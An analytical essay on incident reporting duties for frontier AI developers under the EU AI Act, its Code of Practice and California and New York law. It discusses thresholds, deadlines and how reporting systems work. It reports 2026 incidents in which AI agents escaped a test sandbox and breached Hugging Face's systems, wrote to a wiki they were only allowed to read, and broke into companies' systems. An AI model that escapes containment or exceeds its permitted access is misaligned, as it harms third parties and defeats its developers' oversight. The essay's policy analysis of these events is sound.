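# Serious incident reporting for frontier AI developers: why a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and why the information must be recorded in advance

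## The reporting duty and the two claims attached to it

Serious incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when a product or an activity has led to grave harm. Airlines, hospitals and drug makers have had such duties for decades. Since 2 August 2025, the companies behind the most capable AI models have had one too in the European Union, and some US states have passed comparable laws with their own definitions. The EU's code of practice for these companies, which most of them have signed, makes two claims about the duty in a short explanatory paragraph. The first is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The second is that companies need to keep records in advance, because information collected only after an incident is often incomplete.

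### Who has to report, and what

"Frontier developer" is a loose term for a company that trains models at the leading edge of capability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses it in calling the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from such companies. The AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that imposes the duty, instead uses a legal category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. It carries systemic risk, roughly, when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models on the market, so that a failure could do harm on a large scale. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic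 steps.

This group was meant to be small. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules, according to their statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Their examples, from July 2025, were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also warned that the fixed threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, adjusted it. Under the Act, as the Commission's *Article 52* summarises it, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criteria, or of learning that it will meet them, and may argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the category.

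The duty falls on the provider, which for these models means whoever develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the market. The definition, which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes from Article 3(3), covers free models as well as paid ones. A company that builds its own product on another company's model is a downstream provider and does not have this duty. A company that adapts someone else's model usually does not have it either, because such companies become providers of the model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

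Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents, together with possible measures to correct them. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A serious incident is an event tied to an AI system or model that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a list of grave harms, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Although people usually call this a reporting duty, two of its three verbs, "keep track of" and "document", concern record-keeping.

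The lawmakers also explained the duty in a recital, an introductory paragraph of a legal text that gives reasons and guides interpretation but imposes no duty of its own. The European Commission's *Recital 115* reproduces the text, which concerns cases where, "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", the development or use of a model causes a serious incident. The lawmakers were evidently thinking of a provider that took precautions and still had an incident. Because the recital covers development as well as use, an incident during a company's own testing is not outside the duty merely because no customer was involved.

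The Act contains a second reporting duty with a confusingly similar name. Article 73 will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (September 2025) concerns that duty. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the draft guidance does not address Article 55(1)(c), although a company under both duties would benefit from aligning its procedures.

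### The Act, the Code and the template

Only the Act binds everyone in the category, but it does not set a number of days for "without undue delay" or list the "relevant information" to be reported. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) fills these gaps for the companies that choose to sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, published on 10 July 2025, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the third is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter's ninth commitment lists what a report under Article 55(1)(c) should contain and sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

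The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden than other providers can expect. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duty under Article 55 and must demonstrate compliance by other means.

In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which is enough to bring it under the commitment on incidents. Meta was not on the list. The list had 28 names in April 2026, but those that have since dropped off are small organisations such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing.

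Last, on 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reports under Article 55(1)(c). According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields match the information that the Code's ninth commitment calls for, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Article. Following the Code is one way to meet the Act's requirements. The Commission said it wanted to make reporting consistent and transparent and to help providers meet the Code's commitments, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

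The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a date that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. The AI Office can now demand information, demand access to a model to test it, require measures against a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists these powers and adds that the AI Office still prefers to start with technical talks and use the powers only when talks are not enough.

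The AI Office soon used the mildest of its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sorts these requests into two groups. In the first, more than 30 companies had to explain how they handle copyright and training data. The second concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of the second group, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

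Incident reporting has been uneven in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had carried out an attack, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that both companies had briefed them before going public, but such a briefing is not necessarily a report under Article 55. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), a Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted a formal incident report about thousands of agents that had used a German wiki for developers as their own noticeboard between May and July. The spokesman would not say when the report had arrived.

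The Commission knew of another incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). This is not necessarily a breach, because, as Euractiv notes, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies. The legal scholar Herbosch (2026) sees the same weakness in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. He considers the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, reportable, but says future incidents may not be.

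### The tenth recital

The Code has recitals separate from the Act's. Its safety and security chapter opens with ten of them, and the last, headed "Serious Incident Reporting", is four sentences long.

In the first, the signatories recognise that to report a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". An admission is a statement by a party that others can use as evidence against it. Wrongdoing is the breach of a legal duty or a failure to take due care, and a company can help cause a harm without either. The sentence covers only what the act of reporting concedes, so it leaves open whether the company did something wrong and whether the facts in the report might help someone prove it. The signatories offer no argument for the sentence, and the rest of the recital is about a different subject.

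In the second sentence, Signatories recognise that they cannot keep track of, document and report the relevant information "at the model level only in retrospect", once an incident has occurred. The phrase "at the model level" distinguishes what the model's provider needs to know from information about the product built on the model. If a downstream provider's customer is harmed, the product's records may show what the customer saw but little about which version of the model was running or which of its safeguards had failed.

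The reason is in the third sentence. Information that could bear on the lead-up to an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the signatories learn that anything has happened. The concern is, in effect, the discovery lag, the time between an event and the provider's learning of its model's part in it. This lag may be long, and a company that learned of every incident within an hour would face much less risk of finding its records overwritten.

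In the last sentence the drafters draw the conclusion: all this "justifies" processes and measures to record relevant information "before serious incidents occur".

The argument is a little loose, because the second sentence uses "cannot" while the third supports it only with "often" and "may". If information is sometimes lost, a company relying on hindsight alone will sometimes fail to reconstruct what happened. It does not follow that hindsight is always useless, or that every kind of record deserves the same effort. The argument still holds because the word "only" in the second sentence limits the claim to companies that do nothing in advance. The recital does not specify how much companies should do in advance.

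The claim that information must be recorded in advance also has more support outside the recital than the claim that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55(1)(c) itself requires keeping track and documenting, and the ninth commitment spells out those duties, so a signatory that doubted the recital's reasoning would still have to keep records. The claim about admissions has no counterpart in the wording of the Article or in any measure under the ninth commitment. How a court or regulator would treat it depends on its legal force, and a recital has little of that on its own.

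### Whose statement it is

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal on the November template, attributes both claims to the Commission. According to the note, the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing and considers it essential to record the information in advance. This attribution would reassure a company deciding whether to report, because the Commission is the enforcer and its assurance about how it regards a report is worth more than the company's own opinion.

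Nine outside experts led the drafting of the chapter, which is part of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its title page names the three chairs, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs. The Commission appointed them, and they describe themselves as independent. They worked through several rounds of drafts with comments from providers, civil society and other experts. They made "the Signatories" the grammatical subject of the tenth recital. Read literally, then, it is the companies that may one day have to report who recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The recognition does not include the Commission, any court or injured party, or Meta, which has not signed.

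The November template could make the Commission itself a source of the assurance, if it contains the same wording. The descriptions by Digital Policy Alert and MLex mention fields, consistency and compliance but neither of the two claims, and both are too brief to settle the point. The note by act legal is better evidence that the template or its accompanying text repeats the claims. However, its phrasing about information that is dispersed and easily "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" almost exactly matches the recital, which is four months older, so the note may be drawing on the recital instead. It is therefore safest to attribute the assurance to the Code's drafters and signatories. The Commission supports it indirectly, having published the Code and confirmed it as adequate as a whole, but has not thereby promised how it will treat any particular report.

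The two claims depend on each other in practice, because the first concerns a company's willingness to report and the second its ability. A company that is willing to report but has no records will have little to put in the form, and one with excellent records may still keep quiet if it expects the report to be treated as an admission of wrongdoing. The claims also conflict somewhat, since the records that make a full report possible are the ones an opponent in court would most like to see.

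## What has to be reported, and when the clock starts

Before a company can worry about how a report will look in court, it has to decide whether an event counts as a serious incident at all. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, it does so when an incident or a malfunction in an AI system results, directly or indirectly, in one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
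- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition depends only on the harm and its cause, not on fault, so a careful company and a careless one have the same duty to report the same event.

The Act does not explain how bad a harm must be to count as serious. The most detailed official guide is the European Commission's 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. It covers the reporting duty for high-risk systems, but the duty for general-purpose models rests on the same definition, and the AI Office would need a good reason to interpret it differently.

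The draft counts these as harm to health: life-threatening illness or injury, impairment of the body (even if temporary), a stay in hospital, and treatment that prevents a life-threatening condition or an impairment. It also counts psychological illness serious enough to keep a person from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. This last item matters most for chatbots, which can't physically injure anyone.

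A disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft's examples of irreversibility include damage that requires physical rebuilding, contaminated water or soil, and the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore. An attack that shut down a hospital's computer systems for two days but left everything recoverable would probably fall outside this category, though it could still be reportable if it harmed patients.

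The Act does not use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights, but under the draft only those that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale should be reportable. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Harm to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test works better for a wrecked machine than for a compromised server. For environmental harm, under the draft, seriousness depends on the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

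Under the European Commission's draft, an incident "directly or indirectly" causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect even when a human decision comes between the system and the harm, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and treats the patient wrongly. The draft limits this to the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. It is unclear how that limit would apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

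### Whether a cybersecurity breach is enough

The Code's deadlines are in Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Three of them match those in Article 73 for high-risk systems: two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Under the fourth, which has no counterpart in the Act, signatories have five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and exfiltration means an intruder or the model itself moves them out of secure storage.

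If someone steals a model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed, Measure 9.3, read on its own, requires a report within five days. But the chapter's glossary gives priority to the Act's definition of any term that Article 3 defines, including "serious incident". On that reading, the five-day deadline applies only to a breach that also leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49).

The counterargument is that weight theft and cyberattacks are reportable even before they cause harm. The chapter's ninth recital calls for an interpretation that helps assess and reduce systemic risk, and a category for stolen weights would achieve little if the company could wait until the theft caused harm before reporting it. The drafters also would not have needed to list cyberattacks separately if they meant only attacks that were already reportable as harm to people or property.

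The glossary's rule is more specific, so a breach without any listed harm is probably not a serious incident in law. A signatory that did not report one would still depart from the plain wording of a measure it promised to follow, and would have to explain that to the AI Office. Meta, which has not signed, could rely on the Act's four categories alone. In many real breaches this distinction won't matter, because a large leak of personal data may infringe obligations that protect a fundamental right.

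### Deadlines and updates

The deadlines run from when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. If a model contributes to a power grid failure, the grid's operator knows at once that something is wrong, but the model's provider may learn of its part weeks later and has two days to report from then. Signatories don't need proof that their model caused the harm, because Measure 9.3 also covers cases where they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. A company therefore can't delay the report until its investigation is complete.

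The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, and what the company has done or recommends. The root cause analysis can come later. If the company lacks some of this information, it says so in the report. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

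An incident counts as "resolved" once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. The 60 days don't begin until then, so in a difficult case the signatory may send monthly updates for a long time before it has to submit a complete account. Measure 9.3 also allows exceptions to the initial deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", but gives no examples.

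The two- and fifteen-day limits come from the Code, although Fortune (2026) attributes them to Article 55 itself. For a provider outside the Code, the only time limit is Article 55's "without undue delay".

### The rules in California and New York

Some of the same companies also have duties in the United States, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for laboratory staff. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

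| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | A serious incident under Article 3(49) | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| The Code, Measure 9.3 (signatories only) | The model's involvement, or reasonably likely involvement, in a listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, all from awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
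| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; a catastrophic risk that materialises; or a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
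| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | New York State authorities |

The American triggers cover fewer harms than the EU's, but they also cover some incidents that harm nobody. If a chatbot's advice contributes to one person's death, an EU signatory has ten days to report it. In California, the same death is reportable only if it fits one of the listed types, such as loss of control or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike Article 3(49), it also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, even if nobody is harmed, unless the behaviour appeared in a test designed to provoke it.

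### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had contained the attack and told the police, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes how models OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

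OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv. Whether it had to is a matter of dispute.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the incident likely falls outside the Act's reporting requirements because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models already on the market. He calls this gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

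There are two replies. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and this test arguably became a real-world test when it reached Hugging Face. But the phrase more naturally describes a trial that a company plans outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for this test to leave it. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers disagree about what follows when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

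The other reply is that the models included a released one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, notes that Sol took part and was available in Europe. If Sol was already on the market when the test ran, the exemption for pre-release testing does not cover it. The test may have used a special version of Sol, but that would not help OpenAI, because the Code's glossary generally treats the versions of a model together, including those with few or no safeguards. This reply is weakest on how much Sol contributed to the attack, because OpenAI has described the model chiefly responsible as an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

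Most of the public argument has been about the testing exemption, but whether the harm qualifies seems at least as doubtful. Nobody died, and no public account describes irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records that the attackers stole no customer data, which weakens the case for an infringement of fundamental rights. The monitor classes the event as an incident, but the OECD's basic definition of an incident does not require serious harm. The remaining grounds are serious harm to property, for which few supporting facts are known, and the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which the intrusion easily fits.

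Herbosch accepts the case for a duty to report. That case is stronger under the Code than under Article 3(49), and OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had good reason to act as though it was obliged to report. Its decision does not settle whether the next company must report, particularly if that company has not signed the Code or its escaped model is entirely unreleased. Küsters wants the Commission to say how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests, either in the Code or in guidance on Article 55.

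### The German wiki

In OpenAI's other well-known case of the summer, its agents used a dormant German wiki, DseWiki, as a noticeboard. This incident unfolded more slowly and did less visible damage. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July 2026. Other outlets report about 18,000 posts in total. The agents were allowed to read the site but not edit it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, and they found a way around the restriction.

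*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) compares the episode with each of the four harms. Nobody died or fell ill, infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Hennis thinks a case can be made only for harm to property, but posts on a dormant wiki fall well short of serious harm. He is a consultant giving his own reading of the text, though that reading seems sound.

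The answer is a little less certain under the Code. The agents exceeded their authority by writing where they were only allowed to read, and the researchers found that some had also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. This could count as a cybersecurity breach, though calling it "serious" would be a stretch. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the episode doesn't fit cleanly into either of the Code's categories, security breaches or serious harm. OpenAI treated the intrusion at Hugging Face as a security incident and the wiki as misalignment, the industry's term for models behaving in ways nobody intended. According to NDTV, OpenAI later said that it had not disclosed the wiki because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

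News outlets contradict each other on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki incident. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and the ABC Color article both say the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki incident. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes the spokesman as saying, "We have indeed received an incident report," which fits both accounts because he did not name the incident. Reporters who asked about the wiki may have received an answer about Hugging Face. Euractiv's account is later and distinguishes the two incidents, so it is more likely that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

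If so, the company reported what looks like its most serious known incident and left out the wiki and RubyGems cases. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The law arguably allows that reading, at least for the wiki.

At the same press conference, the Commission's spokesman warned developers that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise and accurate about the measures they intend to take. The warning has some force now that the Commission can impose fines. But it concerns what a report contains, and doesn't address whether a company has to report an event like the wiki in the first place. Outsiders also cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, because the date of its report has not been disclosed.

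### Discovery lag and reporting delay

A report can be late because the company learned of the incident late or because it waited after learning of it. Both delays occurred in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI agents gained access in June 2026, this was discovered in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

The time from June to August is the discovery lag. No reporting deadline could have shortened it, since a company cannot report an event it does not know about. The reporting delay ran from the discovery to 10 September and lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the company made the discovery. The EU's deadlines do not govern a report to the Australian government, but they are a useful comparison. The report would have missed a five-day deadline even if the discovery had come on 31 August, and would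 have met a fifteen-day deadline only if the discovery had come on 26 August or later. A longer gap might be excusable under the Code if the company first found the access and only later learned that its own model was responsible.

In the wiki case, the agents' activity began in May, and OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks when the company acknowledged it on 5 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first, and OpenAI named its models within days. The Code's five-day period would have started with that announcement at the latest, and so would have ended by 26 July.

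Because the clock starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, the Code penalises slow reporting but not slow detection. A company that monitors its agents closely will therefore have more deadlines to meet than one that doesn't. Measure 9.1 partly corrects for this by directing signatories to search police and media reports, social media and research papers for incidents, and to tell users and other companies how to report them.

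### How high the threshold should be

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the industry's view that the reporting threshold should stay high. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies arguing for a high threshold are the ones with the duty to report.

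The Forum wants lawmakers to tie reportable incidents to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It argues that if the definition is too broad, authorities will receive so many reports that they miss the important ones. Companies will also interpret a vague definition differently, which would make the results impossible to compare. The Forum wants near misses and odd behaviour left to voluntary channels, where companies can discuss them without fear of penalties. It also warns against deadlines that assume a finished root cause analysis, because they lead to premature and unreliable reports.

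The Code already largely meets the point about deadlines, since a company can send the root cause analysis after the initial report. The argument about volume is plausible, but the events of 2026 offer little support for it, because few cases are known so far and the complaint in Brussels is about missing reports. The Forum also doesn't distinguish between a precise threshold and a narrow one. "Any unauthorised access by a developer's agents to another organisation's systems" would be a precise but broad trigger. The EU's "infringement of obligations" is vague, even though the draft guidance gives it a narrow meaning. The Forum has a good case for precision, but how narrow the trigger should be depends on what authorities would do with the extra reports.

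Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, conclude nearly the opposite, that current rules miss too much. They built an escalation framework, a procedure for deciding which incidents need international attention, and compared it with the rules in force in April 2026. The assessor applies eight criteria in order, starting with whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the field, as it may for military uses. Some events then lead to immediate escalation, even if no harm has followed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage abroad, and near misses.

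The team tested the framework on ten incidents, checking whether it would have triggered an alert, at which step, and on what evidence. They then varied the details of the incidents to see when the result changed. Five incidents led to escalation, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to a lesser alert. The framework discarded the other three: an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role, a military targeting system, and a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

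The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well for harms that build up. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images per hour of people who had not consented. A single image might not reach the severity threshold, so assessors could escalate the case under the framework only because one criterion let them treat the images as a group. Even then, the case did not reach the required level in any category on the written severity scale, which suggests that the escalation rested partly on the assessors' judgement.

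Gomez and colleagues trace such gaps to four features of existing law. Most triggers, including nearly all of Article 3(49), apply only after harm has occurred. Each incident is judged separately. Some thresholds, like the one for fundamental rights, are legal concepts that a developer can't measure in its own data. And the rules are written for events with a distinct beginning and end.

The evidence is limited because the sample has only ten incidents, the team chose and scored them itself, and its threshold for international escalation differs from a company's duty to report. Still, the first criticism applies directly to the wiki, where the warning sign came without a listed harm. It also makes the dispute over Measure 9.3 more important. The Code can require a report before anyone is hurt if a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable on its own, but it mostly loses that ability if the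 Act's definition prevails.

The fourth feature is the hardest to fix by rewording a definition. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure doesn't describe a single incident, so there is no date from which a fifteen-day deadline could run. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banking, where firms track their losses from fraud and raise the alarm when these exceed an agreed limit. An AI company would report an abnormal rise in the rate of harm, which it could detect only if it had already measured the normal rate.

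## Why authorities ask for reports, and what earlier reporting systems achieved

How low the reporting threshold should be depends on what an authority wants the reports for. It needs few reports to punish offenders, but many to spot a new kind of failure before anyone dies, including some about events that hurt nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare. It distinguishes two goals, safety learning (using past incidents to prevent new ones) and accountability (holding someone responsible for harm already done). Safety learning covers several tasks that need different information at different speeds.

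### What an authority can do with a report

The simplest purpose of a reporting system is to warn others of a danger that still exists. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). A single report to a central body might have prevented the crash.

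In an emergency, harm is already under way, so officials need to know quickly to help contain it, and the explanation of why it happened can come later. California's 24-hour notice for imminent danger and the Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure make most sense for this purpose. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest phased reports like the Code's, so that officials can judge from the first one whether they need to step in.

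Learning across companies is slower. An analyst compares many reports and looks for a cause that no company could have identified from its own few cases.

An authority can also use reports to check a company's predictions. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess those risks in advance. If a provider judged some kind of misuse very unlikely and three cases follow within six months, its method was probably wrong, and its estimates for other risks should be reviewed too. The authority can make this comparison only if reports identify the company and the model.

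Accountability also requires reports to name the company. A regulator that knows what happened and at which company can order corrections or impose a penalty. Companies that must report their failures may take more care to avoid them.

### How pooling reports reveals a pattern

One failure at one company may look like bad luck, while a second of the same kind suggests a pattern. Suppose that eight companies each meet a particular failure once in two years on average. If the failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a year follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting unconnected events. With an average of λ failures a year, the probability of two or more in one year is

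1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ),

where e is about 2.718. For a single company λ is 0.5, which gives a probability of about 9%. For a body that receives the reports of all eight companies λ is 4, and the probability is about 91%. Starting from nothing, a company would wait four years on average for its second case, and the central body six months.

The calculation assumes equal rates, independence and full reporting. The assumption of equal rates matters least, because the 91% depends only on the total for all eight companies. Unequal rates do change the 9%, since a company with most of the users may have most of the failures and see the pattern on its own.

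Whether failures at different companies are independent matters more. If all eight companies used the same faulty software component, and it failed everywhere at once every two years on average, the central body would receive eight reports together or none, so its chance of seeing two or more in a year would be only about 39%. Incomplete reporting also lowers the chance a lot. With independent failures, it falls from 91% to 59% if companies report half of their cases, and to 26% if they report a quarter. Even with full reporting, an analyst has to notice that two companies have described the same failure in different words.

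### Why a company left to itself reports too little

Reporting an incident harms a company's reputation, exposes it to legal action and takes up staff time. The company gains little from the report, because it already knows what happened. Most of the benefit goes to its competitors, who can avoid the same failure, and to the public.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company loses 3 units by filing a report and each of the other seven companies gains 1. Each report then leaves the eight companies 4 units better off in total. If all eight file one report each, every company loses 3, gains 7 and ends up 4 ahead. But a company that stays silent while the others report ends up 7 ahead. Each company therefore has a reason to stay silent whatever the others do, even though all eight would be better off if everyone reported than if no one did.

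Real companies have other motives, and may want to be the first to describe an incident that will come out anyway. But the evidence that Wei and Heim collect from other industries mostly fits the simple account. When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave the regulator misleading and confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problem the regulator had identified. In cybersecurity, some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data.

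A legal duty changes the calculation by attaching a cost to silence. It also assures each company that its competitors have to report too.

### Where learning and accountability conflict

Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare, because the two often require opposite design choices. If companies expect a fine, they may not report voluntarily, and the authority learns nothing. If the authority promises not to use reports against the companies that send them, it gives up some of its best evidence of wrongdoing. One solution is to run two systems, such as a protected channel for learning and a separate one through which citizens can prompt the regulator to audit a company.

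Their framework has seven design choices. The table applies it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the American scheme they call the gold standard for voluntary reporting, and to the EU's reporting duty for AI providers.

| Design choice | ASRS | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability, with some learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, to NASA, which does not regulate them | Model providers, to the AI Office, which does |
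| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and rights; also security under the Code |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses | Grave harm, with the dispute over cybersecurity breaches |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it returns the identifying strip | The AI Office |
| What follows | Alerts, studies and a public database without names | Possible requests for information, ordered measures or fines |

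The two kinds of system differ in every row of the table. In the tenth recital, the Code's drafters took from learning systems the idea that a report should not count against whoever sends it. They applied it to a reporting duty that has most of the features of an accountability system. The idea may still be right, but most of the evidence for it comes from systems with a different design.

### Protected reporting in aviation

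The US government created ASRS in response to the TWA crash, and it began operating in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and receives the reports. NASA stamps the strip that identifies the reporter, sends it back as a receipt without keeping a copy, and removes any other details that might identify them. The FAA may not use the reports to enforce its rules, except for those about accidents and crimes.

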